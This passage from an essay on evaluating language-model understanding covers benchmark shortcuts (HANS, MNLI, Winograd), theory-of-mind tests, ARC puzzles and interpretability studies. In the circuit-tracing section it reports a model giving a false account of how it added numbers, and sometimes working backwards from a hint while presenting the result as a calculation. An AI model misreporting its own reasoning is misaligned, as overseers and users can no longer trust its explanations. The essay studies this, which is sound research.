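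In a 2016 competition, the best of six systems got only 58% of a preliminary set of pronoun problems right. But in May 2019 a language model scored 72.5% on a set of 273 Winograd sentences, and that November another scored 90.1%, close to the human score of about 95%. Developers had trained these models on large amounts of ordinary text and then on similar pronoun problems. A program can answer an item by replacing the pronoun with each candidate noun and choosing the version to which the model assigns the higher probability.

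Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped build the test, conclude that solving it does not show common-sense reasoning. Some items broke the test's rules because word associations gave away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired in one version and removed in the other. People talk of repairing roofs far more often than of repairing trees. Pairing the sentences does not prevent this problem, because changing the word also changes which answer the association favours. Researchers found 37 such items among the 273. These cannot explain the 2019 scores by themselves, since a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. But other researchers found that scores also fell considerably when they changed the training and scoring to remove further artefacts.

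Kocijan and colleagues also acknowledge their own mistake in assuming that, because people use common sense to work out what "they" refers to, a machine would have to do so too. The designers had also decided not to ask for explanations because nobody knew how to mark them. Later models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any large set of short, similar items can test common sense adequately. They suggest asking free-form questions about long documents or questioning a system interactively, although both are harder to score.

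Other researchers tried to repair the test with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 sentences filtered to remove easy associations. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, reworded its validation sentences so that the gap to fill always came at the end. All ten models they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, losing 8 of its 28 points above chance. Memorisation explained little of the loss. But the rewording also changed the scoring, so part of the drop may come from the method of measurement. The researchers compared the probabilities of the words after the gap in the original sentences, but of the words that filled the gap in the reworded ones.

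The ten models are all several years old. Gevers and colleagues cite a WinoGrande score of 87.5% for GPT-4, compared with 94% for people. Most of the sentences in the original challenge have appeared in text that developers use for training, so a high score on it from a current model would show very little.

### Inference from shared words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were simply answering yes whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".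 Training on MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs, would do little to correct this, because 2,158 of its training examples fitted the rule and only 261 contradicted it.

They built a test called HANS around three versions of the rule. One version accepts any hypothesis made from the premise's words. Another accepts any unbroken run of those words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The third accepts any complete clause or phrase in the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". For each version, they wrote five sentence patterns where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each pattern. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis because it was absurd. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant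 constructions in MNLI's training examples.

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, all did well on ordinary MNLI items. On HANS, they were nearly always right where the rule worked, but mostly scored below 10% where it failed. BERT scored 0% on items that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Guessing would have given 50%, so the difficulty of the sentences alone doesn't explain scores this low.

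When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same kinds to the training set, enlarging it by about 8%, most of the models did very well, so the failure came largely from the training examples. It is less clear how much grammar the models had learnt. When the researchers left some sentence patterns out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them correctly but scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis, probably because it had seen many passives that did not.

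*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training, scored 84.6% on MNLI but only about 10% on the HANS items where word overlap is misleading. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores and found that their scores on those items ranged from 5% to 55%, so how badly a particular copy will do on them can't be predicted from its MNLI score.

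The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measured a model's reliance on the rule as its score on items that fit the rule minus its score on items that contradict it. Larger models and longer training reduced this reliance. But *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) mentions an earlier experiment in which the much larger GPT-3 did no better on HANS than RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after the same training on MNLI. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, without special training for the task, on HANS and four other collections. The models did poorly on nearly all of them with no worked examples in the prompt, and much better with even one.

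### Removing the words that matter

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, provide more recent evidence about inference. They tested eight language models, among them Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on MNLI. Each item has three possible answers, because the hypothesis may follow from the premise, contradict it or do neither. The researchers then deleted every noun. People find many of the resulting items difficult or impossible, so a model that keeps answering correctly must be using something else. They measured how much of its above-chance performance a model retained:

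R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy of a guesser, here one third. OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on whole sentences and retained 70% of its margin over guessing, so it was still right about 72% of the time without any nouns.

One explanation is that the models had memorised MNLI. Another is that the people who wrote its hypotheses left clues in them. When asked to contradict the premise, for instance, they often added "not" or "never", and these words remain when the nouns are removed. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labels 54.3% of MNLI items correctly.

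Two findings count against memorisation. First, premises from the first two parts of ANLI turned up far more often than premises from MNLI in the training text of OLMo, the only one of the eight families whose training text is public. Yet seven of the models retained 36% to 70% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which its makers designed to fool models and so to contain fewer clues. (Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, retained 43% and 38% respectively.) Second, items whose premises the researchers found in OLMo's training text were no more robust than the others.

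The researchers then made new items from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid the known clues, and volunteers checked the answers. The table shows each model's score on the unaltered clue-free items, then the percentage of its above-chance performance that it retained after the deletions.

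| Model | Clue-free items, unaltered | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, clue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, clue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6% | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0% | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
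| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2% | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9% | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When the researchers removed the nouns, every model kept more of its performance on the items with clues than on those without. When they kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the advantage reversed. This is what one would expect if the models used the clues, and memorisation cannot explain it because the items were new.

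All eight models got more than 93% of the unaltered clue-free items right, so they can draw such inferences when the known clues are missing. The items were fairly easy, and only one volunteer, who was not a native English speaker, checked most of them. Even so, this result makes it hard to apply McCoy and colleagues' verdict on the 2019 models to current ones. Current models will use a clue when there is one, but they do not seem to need it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a score on a benchmark like MNLI cannot show whether a system understands, since a system that uses clues can score the same as one that draws inferences.

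Models can also answer questions without using the text they are given. In BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when researchers removed the passages, probably because they had learned the answers in training. A doctor might also answer without the passages, and we would not conclude that she lacked understanding, only that the test had not shown whether she read them.

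### Stories about false beliefs

A model can follow every sentence of a story and still misjudge what someone in it knows. The ability to keep track of other people's mental states is called theory of mind, and psychologists have tested children for it since 1983 with false-belief stories. In these stories, a character puts an object in one place, and someone moves it while she is away. A child who expects her to look where she left it can distinguish what she believes from what is true.

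In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested eleven models on 40 new tasks. In one kind of story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and has not looked inside. Each task also had three control stories in which the character's belief was true, for instance because someone had told her what was in the bag, and reversed versions of all four stories. To pass a task, a model had to get all eight right, which a system guessing between two answers would do about once in 256 attempts. The older models passed no tasks, GPT-3.5 passed 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about the same as six-year-olds.

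Kosinski had circulated his first results in early 2023, and the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman soon replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a version in which Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. In another version, she cannot read, so she learns nothing from the label. Ullman gave examples of failures, not a success rate, and argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. Kosinski's controls partly meet this objection, because a model that always ascribed a false belief would fail them. But they cover only some of the ways a person can learn what is in a bag.

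In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on tests covering false beliefs, irony, hints and social blunders. GPT-4 matched or exceeded the human scores on most of the tests but did badly on social blunders. As Keller and Eisenmann note, critics objected that many of the stories came from published tests and were probably in the model's training data. For a separate study, Chen and colleagues wrote new questions, on which GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

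In the 2025 paper *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argue that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they have not decided whether a model should match people's answers or the computations behind them. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagreed about falling objects in much the same way. For researchers who want matching computations, altering the test items is a way to rule out other computations that could produce the same answers. Hu and colleagues add that many items also require abilities other than theory of mind.

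Matthew Riemer and colleagues object, in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), that most tests measure only whether a model can predict what someone else will do or think. They call this literal theory of mind, and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to the other person. People who can predict others usually adapt to them as well, but a model might correctly predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock again and still fail to play paper. In their experiments, leading open models often predicted their partners well but responded to them poorly, even when the partners followed very simple strategies. This resembles the gap between defining a haiku and writing one, except that a partner's next move depends on what the model does.

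These figures describe models from 2022 to 2025, and most of the studies that Keller and Eisenmann cite on the subject in July 2026 concern GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They are poor evidence of how a model from late 2026 would handle a story about a transparent bag. Ullman's stories have also been on the web for more than three years, so testing a current model requires new alterations, such as putting the popcorn in an opaque bag and having the character hear it rattle.

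### Right answers from unintended rules

Alterations are harder to design when every item already has its own rule. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Memorising other puzzles doesn't help much, because the next one will have a different rule.

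*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), by Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues, examined which rules models find in puzzles built around sixteen simple concepts, such as top and bottom or inside and outside. The researchers asked models, including OpenAI's o3, for both the finished grid and the rule, and compared the stated rules with people's. In a hypothetical puzzle, the intended rule is "keep the top object", but the top object in every example is red. A model that gives the rule "keep the red object" may still produce the right grid.

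When the researchers gave the puzzles to the models as text, with numbers for the colours, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people did, but the rules they stated captured the intended concept much less often than people's rules did. When the researchers showed the grids as images, the models produced far fewer correct grids but still stated many of the intended rules, which they failed to apply. Judging the models only by their correct grids would therefore overestimate their grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were text and underestimate it when they were images.

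A model or a person may state a rule other than the one they used to produce the grid. A tester can check this without relying on the explanation by adding a grid with a blue object at the top and a red one at the bottom. If the model keeps the red object, it was not following the intended rule, but if it keeps the blue one, it may have worded its rule carelessly.

Progress since then has been fast. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that Chollet and colleagues released in 2025, the best score in the May 2025 technical report was 3.0%. In September 2026, OpenAI itself reported a score of 95.0%. Claims made in 2025 that language models could not solve such puzzles therefore applied only to the models of that year. The new score also makes it unlikely that the model relied on a single trick, because one trick could not solve so many puzzles with different rules.

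The 95% accuracy does not show that models now find the intended rules. Each puzzle has only a few examples, and an unintended rule that fits them may also fit the one or two grids used to test the solver. The 95% is compatible with the findings of Beger and colleagues, who found unintended rules in models whose grids were mostly correct. Their percentages are for 2025 models, but their objection to relying on accuracy also applies to the 95%. Answering that objection would require asking current models for their rules or testing them on more grids where the intended rule and the alternatives give different answers.

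### What a failure shows

A model that fails an altered item may still have the competence the test was meant to measure. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers readily allow for this in children and animals and should do the same for machines. He recommends comparing people and machines under similar limits. For example, researchers can alter an image so that it looks like static to people but a vision network labels it as a familiar object. They may conclude that the network doesn't see anything as people do, even though it had to choose one of its labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, and guess the network's answer, people agreed with it much more often than expected by chance.

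Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the point to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They describe two mistakes that come from taking people as the standard. The first is to overlook an extra demand of the task that prevents a competent model from answering correctly. The second is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem just because people solve it differently. Madaan and colleagues' results may illustrate the first mistake, because a single worked example probably shows the model what kind of answer the tester wants rather than teaching it what entailment is.

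Ullman's transparent bag may be a similar case. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the errors disappeared when the story stated the consequences of the alteration, such as that the character could see inside the bag. The models had apparently failed to work out what transparency implied, but could say what the character believed once they were told what she saw. This is a reasonable defence of their grasp of belief, but it does not restore the thick claim that they understood the story, because understanding the story includes recognising that a person can see through a transparent bag.

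People also make mistakes on altered items. On a sample of HANS, three linguists scored 97%, but McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers scored 76%. Crowd workers had scored 92% on MNLI. In another experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. If a model makes some mistakes that people also make, it would be unfair to conclude from those mistakes that it doesn't understand English.

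But people and models can make mistakes in different patterns. The crowd workers were right about 75% of the time where the word-overlap rule worked and 77% where it failed, while the models scored nearly 100% and nearly 0%. The workers were sometimes careless or confused, whereas the models behaved as if they were following the wrong rule. A tester who wants to excuse a model's failures by pointing to people's errors therefore has to show that people and the model make errors on the same kinds of cases.

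Sometimes the answer key is at fault. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama 3.1 model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. For one item, 31 of 100 people gave the same "wrong" answer as the model.

### Whether success needs the same allowance

Factors unrelated to understanding can make a competent model fail a test or an incompetent one pass it. Strachan and colleagues found both on the same test. In their stories about social blunders, someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact, and the question is whether the speaker knew it. GPT-4 often replied that the story did not specify this. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly, so it had made the inference but had not given it as an answer. Llama 2 scored better than people on the original stories, but when the researchers varied them so that the speaker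 sometimes did know, it still answered that the speaker did not. Its high score came from a tendency to give that answer.

If models that understand can still fail a test, a pass is weaker evidence of understanding. In the invented test of indirect offers, 95% of the models that understood passed, and so did 60% of those that didn't. If confusing instructions lowered the first figure to 60%, a model would be equally likely to pass whether or not it understood, and neither a pass nor a failure would be evidence either way. Someone who excuses every failure on these grounds therefore can't treat a pass on the same test as strong evidence.

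Trott's *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* describes the opposite inconsistency. Someone who decides in advance that language models cannot understand can take a model's success on a test only as a sign that the test is bad. They cannot present a model's failures as a discovery either, since no result could have changed their mind. Trott prefers to judge models by their behaviour on many different tests, and allows that a model may understand in some ways and not in others.

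Ullman's advice to give failures more weight than average success can be reasonable even if this symmetry holds. The claim that a model keeps track of what people believe applies to transparent bags as well as opaque ones, so one clear failure with no other explanation counts against it, while another success on the usual story adds little support. But the failure counts only against that general claim. GPT-3.5 could fail with the transparent bag and still handle most stories about people who have not seen something, just as someone who misunderstands irony may still follow plain speech.

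Whether a model succeeds or fails, the fair procedure is to name the factor that is supposed to explain the result and then change it. Pi and colleagues did this by spelling out what the character could see, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did it by writing items without clues. Suppose a chatbot says that "The kettle's on" is an offer of tea even when the guest is already holding a full cup of tea. Its defender might say that it overlooked the cup. The tester can then ask what the guest is holding. If the chatbot replies "a cup of tea" and still takes the remark as an offer, the defender needs another excuse, or a reason why a host might offer a second cup.

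## Whether the inner workings matter

Changing test items rules out one rival explanation at a time, and a critic or a defender can usually think of another. Looking inside the network might settle the matter more directly. Nobody can examine a pupil's brain in much detail, but researchers who have a language model's weights can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. Dr Decode, who treats performance as only indirect evidence of understanding, would hope to see directly whether the model understands.

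### Finding a feature and testing whether the model uses it

Single units in a network seldom correspond to anything people have a word for. One unit may respond to dozens of unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns across a whole layer. If a layer has a thousand units, its state at any moment is a list of a thousand numbers, x. A feature is another such list, w. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives w · x, which measures how strongly the feature is present. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a paper they later revised, explain how researchers find a feature and check it:

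1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the states of one layer.
2. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild those states from a much larger set of units, with a penalty for using more than a few units at once. The penalty pushes each unit towards standing for a single feature.
3. They read the texts that activate one of these units most strongly and guess what it responds to.
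4. They check that it responds to that thing in many forms, and that nothing else activates it as strongly.
5. They raise or lower the feature while the model runs, and see whether the output changes as their guess predicts.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge's name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions of the bridge in other languages, and pictures of it. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum activation and asked the model what its physical form was, it replied that it was the bridge.

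The fifth step is essential because the first four show only a correlation. A car's fuel gauge goes up and down with the fuel, but moving the needle doesn't make the car go any further. The method has known faults. The second network may split one concept between several units or pick up statistical accidents, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still dispute how reliable the method is.

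### A board inside a network trained on moves

The best-known inner model of a situation comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give the colour of each disc, which may have changed several times since it was placed.

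As Beckmann and Queloz report, Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It still reliably produced legal moves. The researchers had withheld every game that began with one of the opening moves, about a quarter of the possible games, and the network produced legal moves in those too. It could not have memorised those games, but it might still have relied on a large collection of rules of thumb.

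Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes, which compute w · x + b and check whether the result is positive, did badly. More complex ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. A sceptic could reply that the complex probes worked out the state of each square themselves instead of finding it in the network. An expert could also train a classifier to find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but nobody would conclude that the model understands them.

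Nanda and colleagues then described the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Simple probes could now read every square almost perfectly, so the network had stored the position in a form that needed very little decoding.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues changed the network's internal record of a disc from black to white, and the network then produced moves legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. The network was therefore using the record to choose its moves, and the jet-stream comparison leaves this out.

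This result has limits. Towards the end of a game, the network seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few squares are left. Another team found that the network also used rules of thumb, such as one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. The result shows that training on sequences can produce a model of a situation, but Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot has a model of the host's kitchen.

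### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, which Wittgenstein called "seeing connections". They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own sort of evidence from a model's inner workings.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the many forms in which one thing appears. The main example is the bridge feature. Another is an "eye" feature that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to code that draws eyes.

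In *state-of-the-world understanding*, a model connects features to represent facts. For example, when the bridge feature is active, weights in the next part of the network can activate a feature for being in San Francisco. Experiments that intervene in these parts of the network support this account of how models recall facts. Othello-GPT, which keeps a record of the board, is an example of a model that tracks changing facts.

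*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with one compact mechanism, called a circuit, that covers them all. Here Beckmann and Queloz rely on another experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a one-layer network to add numbers around a circle of 113, where 0 follows 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

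The researchers found that the network had learnt to treat each number as an angle. To add a and b, it in effect gave every possible answer c the score

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where k takes five different values. The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because cos 0 = 1. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answers 12 and 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13. Larger values of k separate neighbouring answers better but give high scores to answers elsewhere on the circle. When the network adds all five, only the correct answer does well on every one.

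The circuit had formed before the network's score on new sums peaked, which happened only as training removed the answers the network had memorised. For a while, then, inspecting the network could have revealed a competence that its test scores understated.

Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit functionally satisfies the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. This seems too generous, because a pocket calculator also has a compact mechanism that works for every sum, and few people think it understands arithmetic. They could answer that the network learned its method by compressing examples, while engineers designed the calculator's. But then whether the circuit counts as understanding depends partly on how it developed, which inspecting the finished circuit doesn't reveal.

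They add that such a circuit is fixed once training ends, and they distinguish this "crystallized" understanding from the "fluid" understanding needed to find a new principle on the spot. Their evidence that models are weak at fluid understanding came from ARC puzzles, but models' scores on these puzzles have since risen steeply.

### Many mechanisms at once

A circuit that researchers find in a model may not have produced a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to circuits like the one for addition. They compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another.

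A language model can fail a test item even though it contains a mechanism that gets such items right. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the form of arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". But other mechanisms respond to whether the sentences are plausible, and they can outweigh this circuit. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if one of its premises is implausible, such as "All vegetations are institutions".

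Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing weights that made little difference to performance on average. The models became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied passage. A benchmark that mixes these kinds of question would combine abilities that depend on partly different weights.

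Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success in tests cannot show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many shallow rules. They accept that people use shortcuts too, but think people are better at overriding them and looking for simpler explanations. Their conclusion about tests is too strong, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis needed only to delete words from test items to show that models were relying on clues. However, broad success on the unaltered items would not have shown this.

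### A stated method and a traced one

Anthropic's researchers compared a model's account of how it reached an answer with what happened inside it. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method they used. It replaces parts of the model with a stand-in made of features that people can more easily interpret, then traces which features activate which others.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Texas became active before it produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, the model produced "Sacramento".

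Researchers traced how a language model computes 36 + 59. One path produced a rough estimate, near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the final digit of the sum, 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign that the model had used this method, which is the one children learn at school.

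Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do the sums without that guide. Its explanation is therefore evidence that it knows the school method, which is a real ability, but poor evidence of how it reached 95.

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, which matters for tests that mark explanations as well as answers. A tester who reads "I carried the 1" may conclude that the model didn't just guess. She would be right, but the explanation is poor evidence for this, because the model didn't actually carry the 1. The explanation may still justify the answer, because it correctly shows why the answer is 95. Similarly, a mathematician can see a result at once and prove it afterwards. Asking for reasons can test whether the model can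 defend its answers, but the tester needs other evidence to find out how it got them.

A model that wrongly describes its method may still be able to add. Most people who add quickly couldn't say what their brains do, and Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details. Models' explanations are also sometimes right. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. But when they gave it a harder problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and presented the result as a calculation.

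The tracing also showed that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active far outside arithmetic questions, which the explanation did not mention. In a list of references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A mechanism that works in such different settings is better evidence of a general ability to add than a hundred correct sums in the same format.

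### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

More recently, Anthropic researchers have looked for features that a model can use for many purposes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a technique that computes a pattern of internal activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. Averaged over a thousand passages, the pattern makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. The researchers call the set of these patterns the J-space.

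Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers changed Claude's internal activity. When Claude had to say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, its internal pattern for "spider" became active, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another experiment, the researchers asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and made the same swap each time, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". All four answers changed to the correct ones for China. This suggests that the model used one shared representation of the country instead of a separate stored answer for each question.

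A third experiment separated writing in a language from answering questions about it, two abilities that normally go together in people. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model used different internal routes for the two tasks, so success at one would be weaker evidence of the other than it is in a person.

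The researchers also removed the active contents of the J-space altogether. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. This is the most important result for anyone who relies on fixed tests, because the multiple-choice scores barely changed despite this loss.

These are a company's findings about its own models, and the technique detects only concepts that a single token can express. The paper compares the J-space to a theory of how information becomes available to consciousness in the brain, but takes no position on whether the model experiences anything.

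### The case for judging by performance

Someone who judges understanding by performance can accept all these findings and still deny that they show whether a model understands. People credited one another with understanding long before anyone knew what the brain does. As Wittgenstein observed, nobody examines the mental apparatus before saying that a child knows the alphabet. If a scan later showed that the child's brain handled letters in an unusual way, her teacher might be curious but would still say that she knows the alphabet.

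Researchers also rely on performance to decide what a mechanism is. The angles in Nanda's network amount to addition because they lead to correct sums. To confirm this, the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit and checked how well the circuit performed alone. If the same circuit had been wired to an output that scrambled every answer, few people would say that the network understood addition. Performance also matters in a case that a defender of inner evidence might mention, that of a woman who can't speak after a stroke but still understands what people say to her. We say she understands because she follows requests, or would speak sensibly if she recovered.

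Inspecting a model's inner workings also produces a neutral record, made up of numbers instead of letters. "The Texas feature became active" is already an interpretation of those numbers, because somebody read the texts that activate the feature and chose its label. Somebody similarly has to decide whether the letter C is an answer.

Researchers can also decode information that a model doesn't use. Keller and Eisenmann report that a simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy from the activity in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model. They conclude that when a model gives a wrong answer, it has sometimes already determined the truth at an earlier stage. The classifier shows that the information was there, but the model may not have used it. To show that it did, somebody would have to change the information and find that the output changes accordingly.

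Even an intervention can mislead. Forcing the bridge feature to ten times its maximum shows that it can control the output, but not how much it contributes at its usual strength. The swap from "spider" to "ant" is better evidence, because it replaces one concept with another and changes the answer in the specific way the researchers predicted.

These arguments refute the view that finding the right circuit is enough to show understanding, but they don't show that the inner workings are irrelevant. Evidence that a model had stored the test items would undermine a claim that it understands based on its score, just as finding a sheet of answers under a pupil's desk would undermine a claim based on the pupil's score. This is true even if nobody had to check for such evidence before making the claim.

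### What people have in common

Examiners can test people's understanding without inspecting their brains, partly because people are so alike. People have similar brains, learn to speak in similar ways and forget most of what they read, so when someone passes a test of new questions, examiners can infer what else that person can do. Language models don't share these traits, so the same inference may be wrong for them.

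Someone who thinks behaviour is enough to show understanding can reply that people don't judge one another's understanding by a theory about brains. They trust one another because long experience has taught them what to expect, and they could come to trust models in the same way. This is partly right, but similarity between human brains can make these judgements reliable even if nobody has thought about it. Experience with one model may also be a poor guide to the next, which developers may have trained quite differently.

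Language models are built differently from people, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that they lack understanding. Even Block, who proposed the lookup machine, accepted that a thinker might work quite differently from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add numbers the way schools teach, but that shouldn't count against it if its method works for as wide a range of sums.

People who accept a model-based account of understanding will want to say that it partly consists in having the right inner structure. Experiments can't settle whether they are right, but evidence about a language model's inner workings can help both sides predict what it will do next.

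### Using inner evidence alongside tests

At present, inspection could not replace behavioural tests even if everyone agreed that it should. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they publish are the successes. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of work in 2025. A claim that a model understands English covers far more prompts than anyone could trace at that rate. Interventions on a model's inner workings are also behavioural tests, because researchers judge them mainly by what the altered model produces.

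Evidence about a model's inner workings is more useful for interpreting scores. It can show which of two explanations for a correct answer is more likely, such as a stored reply or a reasoning step. It can also help testers choose what to test. The findings on Othello-GPT suggest testing it on the last few moves of a game, and the J-space results suggest using tasks with several steps instead of more multiple-choice questions.

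Knowing how a model works inside sometimes suggests what mistakes to expect. A child who adds 36 and 59 but forgets to carry the 1 will get 85 instead of 95. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit might also answer 85 if its estimate is too low, but it might answer 105 if its estimate is too high, which forgetting to carry would not explain. If a tester gave a model harder sums and its answers were ten too high as often as ten too low, the outputs alone would be evidence against its using the school method. But she might never have thought to look for this pattern if nobody had traced the model's circuit for addition.

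## Agents that act, and how their conduct is described

Most of the tests described so far end when the model outputs an answer. Developers now also build agents, in which a program carries out the commands a language model outputs and feeds the results back to it, so a single task can run for hours. If an agent repairing a shop's website changes a line of code and the checkout page stops working, it receives an error message and can try something else, but if it misses the problem, customers will find the page broken.

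On the view that descends from Wittgenstein, what act an output counts as depends on its surroundings, and the agent's work seems to have many of the surroundings that a multiple-choice test lacks. The change to the code has a history, the agent's later conduct shows whether it took the error message as a sign of failure, and the result matters to somebody. But to score the agent, a tester still has to describe what it did, and the score can depend heavily on that description.

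### Three scores from the same runs

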